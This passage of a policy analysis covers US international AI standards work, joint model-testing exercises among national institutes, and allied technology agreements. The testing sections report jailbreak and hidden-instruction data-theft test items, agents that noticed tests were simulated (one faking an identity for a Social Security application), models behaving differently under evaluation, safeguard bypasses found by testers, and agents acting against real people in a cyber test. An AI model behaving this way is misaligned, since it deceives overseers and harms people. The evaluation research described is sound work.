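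NIST issued a revised version of the plan in April 2025. Its catalogue entry describes the changes as "minor editorial updates", still credits USAID with helping to prepare the plan, and keeps "diverse multistakeholder engagement" among the keywords. Unlike the entry for the original, it does not mention the executive order or NIST's expectation that agencies would take further action over the next 180 days. So the recommendations seem to remain, but without the order that gave agencies a reason to carry them out.

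In slides for a March 2026 webinar, NIST (2026) championed an "industry-led, market-driven, and voluntary approach" to international standards, much as it had in 2024. Without public money for newcomers, an industry-led process will mostly include companies that can afford to take part.

### A partnership with eight companies

The Biden administration also tried to include developing countries by giving them better access to AI. Secretary of State Antony Blinken launched the Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI in New York on 23 September 2024. According to the U.S. Department of State's *United States and Eight Companies Launch the Partnership for Global Inclusivity* (2024), the department and Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI together committed more than $100 million. The money was for access to models and computing credits ("compute"), technical training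 ("capacity") and local datasets ("context"). In remarks the department circulated, Blinken presented the partnership as a matter of national interest rather than generosity.

The companies' individual pledges are hard to reconcile with the $100 million total. GovConExec's *Eight Companies Commit to Invest in AI-Related Initiatives* lists more than $12 billion from Microsoft for data centres, connectivity and training in Southeast Asia, Africa and Latin America, and a $120 million fund from Google. Each of these exceeds the total, so the companies were evidently counting spending outside the joint commitment. NVIDIA said it would contribute about $10 million in free training, but Zafar's *US Announces $100 Million In AI Partnership With NVIDIA, OpenAI, Meta* reported $10 million a year. Meta promised more than $10 million over 2024 and 2025 to support open-source AI.

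The government's share was smaller. *Project proposal for the “Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI (PGIAI)” initiative*, a notice from Turkey's Council of Higher Education (YÖK), mentions $10 million from the Department of State. Universities and others had until 31 January 2025, 11 days after Trump took office, to express interest, according to another YÖK notice. Neither the department nor the companies appear to have announced any projects from that call since.

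Even a successful partnership would not have given anyone a vote on a standard. The local datasets might have helped with the content of standards, because testing a model in Swahili requires examples of good Swahili answers. But the partnership treated developing countries mainly as places that needed access to AI. The Trump administration also treats them this way, but relies much more on sales.

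### The American AI Exports Program

In July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14320, which created the American AI Exports Program. Consortia of companies put together packages of AI technology, and American officials promote the approved packages abroad. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets out the rules. A package must include hardware, data systems, AI models, security, and applications for fields such as farming or health care. An American company must lead the consortium. The hardware should normally have at least 51 per cent American content by value, and Americans must normally own at least 51 per cent of the company that holds the rights to the model. An open-weight model from a foreign developer may qualify if an American-owned firm deploys and supports it, but not if the developer is from China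 or another "country of concern".

Foreign companies can join, mostly in supporting roles. In exceptional cases, the Department of Commerce may let one supply the model or most of the hardware as a "National Champion Enterprise", but only in a package for its own country. A French developer could therefore provide the main model in a package for France, but not in one for Senegal.

A consortium must name at least one target market, but it doesn't need a buyer there. Letters from interested customers and descriptions of local partners are optional. American companies can therefore finish a package, and the government can approve it, before anyone in the target country has seen it.

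The programme also spreads standards. Officials consider whether a package's security is consistent with American standards, such as the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, "or comparable frameworks appropriate to the target markets". A buyer's own rules could therefore qualify, although the Department of Commerce decides what is comparable. In a statement from the International Trade Administration, William Kimmitt, the department's under secretary for international trade, said he wanted the world's AI infrastructure to rest on "American technology, standards, and values".

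American companies responded eagerly. The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) counted 78 applications by the deadline at the end of June. The news agency IANS reported in *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) that this was three times what officials had expected, and that officials were worried about staff shortages at the Departments of Commerce and State. The Commerce Department had aimed to decide within about 11 weeks of receiving a complete application. It named the first 33 consortia on 16 November, nearly 20 weeks after the deadline, and renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program.

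One of the 33 packages belongs to Salesforce, a business software company. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes it as running AI agents on Salesforce's own cloud, using models from Salesforce and other companies. American commercial diplomats will offer the packages to foreign customers from a "menu". Approved consortia also get faster reviews of export licences and priority referrals for federal financing. Since 30 November, companies have been able to apply for support for a single deal without covering all five layers. These applications start from an actual opportunity abroad, so they may give buyers more influence over what they get.

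### The New Delhi measures

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, presented the export programme to other governments at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Dallas Express' *U.S. Reveals Tech Corps, Financing, And Standards To Power Global AI Adoption* (2026) lists four measures the United States announced there. The first, the National Champions Initiative, became the export rules' provision for foreign companies.

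The U.S. Tech Corps is a new branch of the Peace Corps, the government's overseas volunteer service. It is meant to send volunteers to help partner countries use AI applications. This addresses a shortage of people who can do this work. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system, for example, still needs someone to connect it to its records and train the staff. Volunteers could also learn where a system fails under local conditions, which would be valuable to a standards committee, but their announced job is deployment and includes no provision for passing on what they learn.

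The financing measures include a Treasury-backed fund at the World Bank to help countries overcome obstacles to adopting AI, and support from the Export-Import Bank, the US International Development Finance Corporation and other agencies. This money could cover equipment that a poorer country cannot buy outright, but it does not pay for delegates to travel to standards meetings.

The fourth measure, NIST's initiative on standards for AI agents, was the only one that concerned writing standards. An open process could give partner countries a say in how agents identify themselves or handle payments. NIST would have to recruit people from those countries, for the reasons it gave in its 2024 plan.

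### Whether customers get a say

The administration's argument starts with adoption. In New Delhi, Kratsios warned that developing countries were falling behind and urged them to use AI in health care, education, agriculture and government services. A clinic without AI would probably gain more from a working system next year than from the right to comment on a draft standard. Using AI also builds expertise, which gives a country more potential delegates to standards bodies.

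The case also rests on national control. Under the programme, partners are supposed to build on American chips, cloud services and models while keeping sensitive data within their borders. Kratsios called this "real AI sovereignty". According to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit* (2026), he rejected global governance of AI and said governance should focus on the needs of particular peoples. On this view, a country does not need a seat on an international body because it can buy the best technology and regulate it at home. Brookings, a Washington think tank, took his remarks as a sign of willingness to adapt American technology to local constraints.

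Critics reply that foreign customers do not write the rules. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) complain that foreign governments have little say in what the programme offers. They propose a different process for the rare deals that are strategically important and that only the government can unblock. The foreign partner would explain what it needs, American agencies would turn that into a request for bids, and the partner would choose among competing American companies. This would give those few buyers more influence over what a package contains, but still none over the standards behind it.

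Control over data also doesn't give a country control over its AI suppliers. A health ministry can keep every patient record in its own capital and still be unable to stop a supplier from raising prices or withdrawing a model. *What I Heard in Delhi About Sovereign AI*, an observer's newsletter, takes the American argument seriously but argues that it does not address the dependence many countries are trying to hedge against. An open-weight model reduces this dependence because the buyer can keep a copy, but the buyer still needs chips to run it.

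A recent rule shows how much control the American government has over advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires a licence to send them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The bureau says these countries present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, meaning that chips sent there may end up with someone else. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. A Brazilian company building a data centre in São Paulo may therefore need a licence for chips that an American competitor in the same city can import without one. The security concern may well be justified, but Brazil did not set the terms, and the rule took effect before the public comment period ended.

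Customers have some power if they can switch suppliers. Lawfare reports that Chinese open-weight models grew from less than 2 per cent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects software developers to many models, in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. But a developer on OpenRouter can switch models in minutes, while a tax office that has moved its records and staff onto one company's cloud might need years.

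Whether buyers get suppliers to change what they sell would be a better test of the argument than sales figures, because the critics also expect countries to buy. The administration's case gets stronger if contracts show suppliers adding languages, accepting local safety tests and helping customers move to a competitor. If suppliers sell the same package in Nairobi and Jakarta and change only the logo, the critics are probably right. Governments would have to publish enough of the contracts for outsiders to compare them.

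Researchers could also count the experts, comments and proposals that each country sends to SC 42 before and after it buys a package, and compare the counts with those of similar countries that did not buy one. They would need to check whether the proposals succeed, especially those that American suppliers oppose. Standards bodies are unlikely to provide all of this data, since NIST found that most do not track the effects of their standards. The answer will also take time because standards take a long time to write.

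## Joint testing with other governments

Governments can compare their findings on a model without waiting for a standards committee. Two testing institutes ask the model the same questions, compare scores, and try to work out the reason for any difference. A score depends on the model, but also on the wording of the prompt, the language, the tools the tester provides, the maximum length of an answer, and the person or program that marks the answers.

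In the autumn of 2024, American testers gave a Meta model a score of 82.7 on a public reading test, and British testers gave the same model 73.3, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. The scores differed because the American testers had given the model more careful instructions. If both countries required a score of 80 before a hospital could use a model to summarise patients' records, American hospitals could use this one but British hospitals could not.

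### The International Network

Both teams belonged to the International Network, a group of government bodies that test AI. The United States hosted the network's first meeting, in San Francisco in November 2024, and was its first chair. The ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only African member. China is not a member, nor is any country in Latin America or South Asia.

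The group was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, when its members met in San Diego and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names. Britain became the network's coordinator when it was renamed, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

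The United States no longer leads the Network, but CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting and brought its own draft guidance. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the United States aims for technical practices that promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Values matter more in choosing what to test than in marking a maths test, where it's hard to see how they would have an effect. For example, one of the Network's exercises had as many prompts on intellectual property as on violent crime.

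The Network has published three joint exercises. The United States took part in the first but is not listed as a participant in either 2025 exercise.

| Exercise | Participants | Models | Subject | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October–November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Llama-3.1 405B | Maths, reading, knowledge in 14 languages | Three public benchmarks |
| Languages, February 2025 | All members except the United States | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | Responses to harmful requests in 10 languages | Up to 699 prompts per language |
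| Agents, July 2025 | All members except the United States | Two unnamed models in the fraud and data-leak tests | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages; cyberattacks | 156 fraud and data-leak tasks per language |

The results of the language exercise came out three weeks after President Trump took office. The change of administration may explain the American absence, but that is a guess.

### Three scores for one model

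The institutes chose easy benchmarks for the pilot because they wanted to learn how to test together rather than discover anything new about Llama. Their experts met every week.

One of the benchmarks, GSM8K, consists of maths word problems for schoolchildren. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, yet Singapore's score was 89.9 per cent and the American score was 96.4. The teams shared their code, read the transcripts together and found two causes. Their software picked the final answer out of the text in different ways and set different limits on how much the model could write. A model that reaches the limit before it states its answer gets no marks.

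After the teams fixed these problems, Singapore's score rose to 96.2. The British score was 94.8, and its margin of error did not overlap with the American one, so a smaller difference in method may have remained.

The reading test, SQuAD2.0, includes questions that the passage doesn't answer, to see whether the model makes up an answer. The institutes deliberately used different prompts for this test. The American testers asked for step-by-step reasoning, wrote detailed instructions and spent time improving them. The British and Singaporean testers used basic instructions. The Singaporean testers also supplied four examples, and the model scored 77.5 in their test.

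This gap is harder to resolve than the one in maths because nobody had made a mistake. The more useful score depends on what the tester wants to know. An attacker will work hard to get the most out of a model, so people testing for dangerous capabilities should do the same. A hospital that plans to use the model with simple instructions may learn more from the lower score.

Only the American institute ran the third benchmark, MMMLU, which covers 14 languages. Llama did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. However, the testers gave it worked examples in English for every question, which may explain part of the gap.

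### Ten languages

Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the language exercise, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Members translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into nine other languages, according to *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026). Most of the prompts concerned crime, private information or copying. Another 251 were jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions. A third model marked the answers, and people who knew the languages checked its marks.

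The human markers accepted an average of 85.1 per cent of one model's answers and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Results in other languages were usually a little worse than in English, but stayed within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English results. The models did worst on jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model handled only about half of them acceptably. Surprisingly, both models did worse on privacy in English than in some other languages.

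The automatic marker disagreed with the human markers on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese answers and 15 per cent of those in Telugu, an Indian language. Errors of that size could hide the differences between languages that the exercise was meant to detect, or create false ones, so Vij and colleagues reported the human marks.

The most common cause of disagreement was an answer that opened with a warning and then helped anyway. One prompt was about running a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair. The answer mentioned legal and ethical considerations but also explained what sort of hair the test needs. The automatic marker accepted this as factual and suitably cautious, but the human marker thought it encouraged the user to go ahead.

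Human markers were not perfectly consistent either, and some changed their minds when they saw the same answer again. A translated prompt also did not always test the same thing as the original. The Canadian team judged the Cantonese answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and found that some requests meant to be malicious no longer were. Most languages had few markers, and the published results come from a single run in each language, so the exact size of the gaps between languages is uncertain. A country that relied on the English results could still miss a real weakness.

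### Fraud, leaks and cyberattacks

The third exercise tested agents and accompanied a Network meeting in Vancouver. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) again lists the United Kingdom, Singapore and Japan as leaders. Singapore ran the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail.

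The testers gave two models simulated tools, such as programs for reading files or sending money. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were harmless requests that led the model to a file containing a hidden instruction to steal data. A third group contained ambiguous requests, such as one to send a document to someone who shares a name with another contact. Most of the tasks came from public benchmarks, but Kenya wrote ten of its own on fraud.

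On average, the larger model passed about 46 per cent of the tasks and the smaller one about 23 per cent. These figures look much worse than those from the language exercise, which used different models and tasks. The larger model's 54 per cent failure rate includes more than harmful actions, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or, in some cases, couldn't work its tools. In English, it failed to carry out about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks. The pass rate therefore mixes safety with competence, and a model that became better at using tools could improve its score without becoming any safer.

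Two models marked the results this time, and they did worse than the marker in the language exercise. One disagreed with people on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks and the other on 23 to 41 per cent, depending on the language. In one case, an agent was asked to transfer money from stolen accounts, and the models classified the request as benign.

Translation was also harder, because the testers had to translate computer code as well as questions. If they changed a name in the task but not in the tool, the tool could stop working. With only 156 tasks per language, a difference of two percentage points was about three tasks. Korea separately tested whether the model's randomness setting mattered. It did five runs at each setting from 0 to 1 and found no significant effect. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones, with one exception that nobody could fully explain.

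Some agents also seemed to realise that the situation was not real. One created a fake identity and submitted an application for a Social Security number, then advised the user to use "such simulations responsibly and ethically". The testers noticed at least seven cases like this in English. The test could not show whether such an agent would have refused if it had believed that the application was real.

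The United Kingdom led the tests on cyberattacks. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) notes that the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran them. The Network does not appear to have published a fourth exercise in 2026. Its members have spent much of the year writing down what they learned from the first three.

### What the members agree on

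On 13 February 2026, the Network published its points of consensus on automated evaluations, which are tests scored by a computer. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight practices. One is that evaluations "should be done for a reason", meaning that testers should decide what they want to find out before they begin, and say so in their report.

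Testers should also explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. They should decide whether they are measuring a model's best or ordinary performance, and choose prompts and settings to match. Doing so would have made the gap in the pilot's reading scores easier to interpret. Even testers with little money should check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts.

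Three more practices are for testers to describe each evaluation separately, explain the main findings in terms policymakers can understand, and show how uncertain the results are and whether they apply outside the test. The last is to consider different languages and cultures, which the exercises had shown to be necessary.

The members left five questions open:

- whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the thing it measures could cause harm
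- what testers should prioritise when time and money are short
- how much they should publish, if the details could help someone misuse a model
- how flexible a standard report template should be
- how to test a whole AI system, with its tools and safeguards, rather than the model alone

The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises answers that three members have since offered. France's institute advises testers to ask what decision a result will inform, start with light tests and go further only if those find something. Singapore's recommends realistic test environments and marking by a mixture of fixed rules, automatic markers and people. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* sets out Canada's position that testers should disclose enough for others to understand and trust the results, but may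 withhold dangerous material, such as questions about biological weapons.

The Network completed its first detailed guidance at its July 2026 meeting in Seoul. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), published under the Network's initials, is much more practical than the February list. For example, under its guidance, testers should not improve their prompts on the questions they use for the final score, because the prompt can end up suited to those particular questions and the score too high. With 200 questions, a tester might use four to become familiar with the model, 146 to improve the prompts and the remaining 50 for the final score.

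American influence is clearer in this guidance than in the 2025 exercises. The members based it on NIST AI 800-2, the draft on benchmark evaluations that CAISI had brought to the Network, and they refer readers to that draft at least ten times. A country can evidently shape the testing method without taking part in the tests if it writes the draft that the other members start from.

However, the guidance leaves out much of what a government would want to know about a dangerous model. It does not cover attempts to break safeguards, studies of whether a model helps people do harm, or tests of how a model tends to behave. It refers readers elsewhere for most of the detail on agents, which the members plan to work on next. It also doesn't explain how to interpret the results, so two governments could follow it, agree on a score and still disagree about whether it is cause for concern.

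### The American-British partnership

The closest cooperation has been between the American and British institutes. On 1 April 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, signed a memorandum of understanding. They agreed to develop a common approach to testing, carry out at least one joint test on a publicly available model and explore staff exchanges. The memorandum placed no obligations on developers.

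Developers nevertheless agreed to give the institutes access to important models before release. The institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, and then OpenAI's o1. Each institute ran its own tests, and they published the results together. In the American tests, o1 solved 45 per cent of 40 public hacking challenges, while the best comparison model solved 35 per cent. Because the two teams had different tests and expertise, one could find a problem that the other had missed.

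The work continued after the American institute became CAISI. In September 2025, OpenAI said that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which the company fixed within one business day. It also said that the British institute had found more than a dozen ways around OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. The two institutes also wrote a paper together on how to analyse evaluation logs, and the Network's guidance cites it.

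In September 2026, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until the American government had tested them, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. An official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners got the models, and claimed that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic did not give the British institute its Mythos 5.1 model.

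The American concern had some basis, since a model that finds software flaws could expose weaknesses in American networks, and the government might want to repair those before more people used the model. But a joint test before release is meant to let two teams look for problems while the developer still has time to fix them. If the British must wait for the Americans to finish, they may get the model too late for the developer to fix what they find.

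The administration reversed the request in October, according to the Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days. It concludes that the institute can no longer take privileged access for granted, and suggests that the institute do more work that doesn't depend on that access, such as helping British testing firms grow.

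A staffing change at CAISI could make the partnership depend even more on the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior CAISI officials will move there and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Cairncross's office had asked the companies to withhold their models from Britain. The move could help the British if it gives them one place to settle disputes, but it would also leave CAISI's scientists less free to continue the cooperation when the White House objects.

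In August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that AI agents had acted against real people during a cyber test in which they had internet access. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened its controls on internet access and began to monitor tests as they ran. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that most testing could resume. For about a week in late September, while its highest-risk cyber tests were paused, the institute also risked losing early access to the models it would have tested.

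### From a shared test to a formal standard

A joint test can become a technical standard if the testers describe the method clearly enough for others to follow. NIST could turn it into a zero draft, or a national body could propose it to SC 42. The nine countries in the Network could probably supply enough experts for a proposal, but they could not win the vote alone. If all nine took part in SC 42 and all of its participating members voted (there were 31 in 2020), the nine would need 12 more votes to reach two thirds.

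Testing methods can also spread without a vote. Several national institutes and independent testers, including some in the United States, already use Inspect, the British institute's free testing software, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. European rules could also encourage adoption. NAAIMES points out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for evaluations that others can reproduce and that reflect real conditions. A developer could follow the Network's voluntary guidance to show that it has met those requirements, which would give the guidance some practical force.

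The rules for keeping logs and reporting settings would be the easiest to standardise, because they don't reveal anything dangerous and remain useful when models change. Tests of dangerous capabilities are much harder to standardise, partly because governments keep the most important ones secret. An American official could tell a Kenyan counterpart that a model had crossed the threshold on the NSA's classified benchmark, but the Kenyan would have to trust the claim. Institutes can publish a method and keep the questions private, but someone outside the institute must then be able to inspect the questions, and governments are unlikely to give that access to every member of SC 42.

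Members' unequal access to models is another obstacle. All the models the Network has named in its joint exercises have open weights, so every member could get them. The British and American institutes have tested closed frontier models before release, but most other members have had to wait until release. If a standard grew out of the British and American work, other countries would be voting on a test they had never run on the models it was written for.

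The British institute, like CAISI, cannot compel a developer to hand over a model, and Britain would need new legislation to change that. A voluntary standard might still make refusal more embarrassing, since a company would have to explain why it had turned down a test its competitors had taken.

Models that recognise tests are a problem for any testing method, and a formal standard could make it worse. The Network's members warn that a model may behave differently when its input suggests an evaluation. Testers can search the transcript for remarks about being tested, but a model may detect a test without producing any. Engineers deliberately programmed Volkswagen's diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and cut pollution during them, whereas a language model could learn similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it. A test with a fixed, public format is easier to recognise,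 and if a committee takes three years to revise it, developers have plenty of time to train on similar material. Any standard would probably have to fix the rules for designing a test and let the institutes change the tasks often.

Governments would also have to pay for this work. CAISI has $10 million a year, and the British institute has around $80 million, based on the ratio ABC News reported. The British institute says on its website that it has more than 100 technical staff, while ABC News called CAISI "tiny". The comparison somewhat understates American resources, because CAISI can draw on other agencies through the TRAINS taskforce. But those agencies have other work to do, and CAISI's own budget has to cover its tests of American and Chinese models, its work on standards and its part in the Network.

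Based on figures in Roll Call, the House bill to establish CAISI in law would authorise funding equal to about a quarter of the British institute's budget. The increase could pay for people to translate prompts, check automated grading and read transcripts, work that the Network's exercises needed in nearly every language. Congress would still have to appropriate the money, because an authorisation only sets a limit on spending.

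## Agreements with allies on technology, supply chains and access to models

The partnership between the American and British institutes began with a short memorandum about testing. Since 2025 the Trump administration has put such cooperation into broader agreements that also cover subjects like quantum computing and exports. This gets AI testing more attention from senior officials, but it can get caught up in their other disputes.

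### The Technology Prosperity Deals

The United States signed a Technology Prosperity Deal with the United Kingdom on 18 September 2025, with Japan on 28 October and with South Korea on 29 October. Under similar clauses in all three, CAISI is to work with the partner country's institute towards best practices in measurement and standards for AI models. The governments also promise "pro-innovation" policies and support for AI exports.

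The deals differ in some ways. The British deal provides for the two institutes to exchange staff, which would help with problems like the one in the pilot exercise on Llama, where each team wrote prompts in its own way. The South Korean deal includes easing burdens on technology companies, such as restrictions on how they host data. American companies had complained about such rules for years, and the clause has more to do with selling services in South Korea than with testing models.

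None of the three deals is legally binding. They record what the governments intend to do but don't require a set number of joint tests or set a deadline for a common standard, so a government could do nothing for years without violating them.

The British deal was also tied to progress on a wider trade agreement. The United States suspended it in December 2025 because American officials thought Britain was moving too slowly on trade barriers such as food rules and its tax on digital services. The institutes could still test models together under their 2024 memorandum, but trade disputes could now delay exchanges of scientific staff.

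### Crosswalks with Japan and Singapore

NIST has worked with allies on "crosswalks", tables that match the parts of one framework to the parts of another. In October 2023 it published one with Singapore, linking NIST's AI Risk Management Framework to AI Verify, Singapore's framework for testing AI systems. In 2024 it worked with Japan's AI Safety Institute on a crosswalk between the NIST framework and the Japanese government's AI Guidelines for Business.

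Transparency shows why companies might want such a table. The Japanese guidelines treat transparency and accountability as separate principles and place explanations of a model's outputs under transparency. NIST's framework combines accountability and transparency in one characteristic of trustworthy AI and lists "explainable and interpretable" as another. A bank in Osaka may have written an account of how its model decides on loans to satisfy the Japanese principle of transparency. With a crosswalk, the bank can see that an American customer will look for parts of that account under two headings.

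A crosswalk saves paperwork, but it doesn't make the two frameworks equivalent. Two items can cover the same subject while one requires much more evidence than the other. Crosswalks also go out of date. The Action Plan told NIST to remove several subjects from its framework, and any Japanese or Singaporean item that NIST had matched to a deleted passage would have to be matched to another passage or left unmatched.

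### The European Union

The Biden administration worked on AI standards with the EU through the Trade and Technology Council, which the two sides set up in 2021. In December 2022 they agreed on a joint roadmap for tools to evaluate AI and manage its risks, and the following year they published shared definitions of 65 terms. The council held its last ministerial meeting under Biden in Leuven, Belgium, in April 2024.

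The Trump administration has dealt with the EU mainly through trade negotiations. In a joint statement of August 2025, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and planned to adopt security requirements in line with American ones, to keep the technology from leaking to "destinations of concern". These requirements cover who can obtain the chips, not whether models trained on them give dangerous advice.

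Technical contacts continue in SC 42 and in the International Network, of which the EU is a member. The definitions are still useful, because testers in Brussels and Washington can hardly compare results if they mean different things by "robustness". But the joint roadmap depended on officials who met regularly to carry it out, and trade negotiators have other priorities.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is a US-led group of countries that cooperate on the supply chains behind AI. Making an AI chip may require a Dutch machine to print its circuits, Japanese chemicals to treat the silicon, and metals refined in China, and a shortage of any of these can stop production.

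Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States signed Pax Silica's founding declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025. The full text, published by Australia's Department of Industry as *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), covers nearly everything that goes into AI, from energy and mineral refining to "frontier foundation models". The signatories call trustworthy systems essential to their security, but they do not define "trustworthy" or mention technical standards or evaluations. They also say they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology.

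The group grew quickly. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), by the Washington think tank ITIF, counts 25 signatories by August 2026. They include the EU, for which the European Commission signed in June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). Joining is fairly easy because the declaration is non-binding, as Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2025), pointed out.

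A separate statement on "AI opportunity", which 35 countries signed in June 2026, is more closely related to standards. In the text from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the signatories aim to "champion a pro-growth regulatory environment" in which companies can test and deploy "secure and trusted" AI. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises this as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. If a signatory made a safety test compulsory, American diplomats could cite the statement in objecting. The signatory could reasonably reply that good tests lead people to trust AI, and that the statement also calls for "trusted" AI.

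Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg, the American official behind Pax Silica, has promised to resist "the extraterritorial reach of censorship and burdensome regulations", according to New India Abroad's *US pushes Pax Silica in AI era pivot*. He seems to mean the EU's digital laws, as American officials see them. However, the founding declaration does not mention AI regulation, so the EU did not give up any part of its AI Act by signing it.

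### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The partners were the six remaining founders of Pax Silica plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, and the EU did not sign.

Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), which draws on a State Department release, reports that the signatories want to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. Sensitive technologies include goods, software, knowledge and manufacturing methods that could give a hostile country a military or economic advantage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy networks, communications and the digital platforms that coordinate them. The signatories also call for stronger enforcement of their national rules on both.

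The declaration proposes five working groups. Little information about them is available beyond their names, so the last column of this table is an estimate of what each could do.

| Working group | Main concern | Possible bearing on standards or safety |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-innovation policy frameworks | Regulation | Could bring members' rules on AI closer together, or discourage new ones |
| Adoption of super intelligence in key sectors | Sales and use | Could lead hospitals or banks to share requirements |
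| Supply chain cooperation | Supply | Little |
| Safe harbours and supply chain security hubs | Supply | Little |
| Security and resilience | Protection from theft and disruption | Could include shared security tests for models |

"Security" in these documents mostly means keeping technology away from thieves and hostile governments. Even if a developer prevented anyone from stealing a model, the model could still help a paying customer write malware. The last working group could address that problem, but nothing in the accounts of the declaration suggests that it must.

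The declaration does not create treaty-like obligations, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026), and any specific measures depend on later decisions. These could include coordinated export controls, which *U.S., nine partners sign deal to secure AI technology supply chains* (Alsaidi, 2026) lists among the initiative's means of cooperation, along with joint projects and new sources of minerals and chips.

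In *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in Science and Technology Daily, two Chinese journalists accused the signatories of building "an exclusive small circle" and blockading the AI supply chain. The group is exclusive, but the declaration falls well short of a blockade because it contains no binding measures.

### Money and a shipping standard

The State Department announced in March 2026 that it intended to put $250 million of foreign assistance into the Pax Silica Fund. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) notes that the announcement was not an appropriation, and could not determine from public records how much Congress had approved or the department had spent.

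One project, the "Silicon Highway", might produce a technical standard. It is a planned system for checking cargo, starting in Panama. If a manufacturer in South Korea shipped AI chips through the canal, the system would compare the cargo manifest with customs and shipping records, use cryptography to verify the shipment, and use AI to estimate the risk that something was wrong. Cargo that qualified would get through faster. The department offered up to $50 million for the project and accepted applications for just over a week in August.

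For the system to work, ports, shippers and customs offices in several countries would have to record and exchange data in compatible ways. According to Bureaucracy Times, the State Department did not name a preferred integration standard and left applicants to propose their own. The winner could therefore design a format that many countries end up using, without it going through the comments and ballots of a committee like SC 42. If the design favoured the winner's own products, competitors would have trouble entering the market later.

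Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* acknowledges complaints that the group is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico. Bean still considers the group the best-placed initiative of its kind, because no country can secure the whole supply chain alone. But he finds few tangible results and warns that the effort will suffer if partners do not see clear benefits. In June 2026, many partners had just seen the United States quickly withdraw a benefit.

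### The order that barred foreigners

Anthropic's Mythos models are good at finding flaws in computer code, which can help a water company repair its systems or a criminal break into them. Before June, Anthropic had let selected organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in health care, power and water, use Mythos to scan their own systems, according to *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The EU was also seeking access to study the model's implications.

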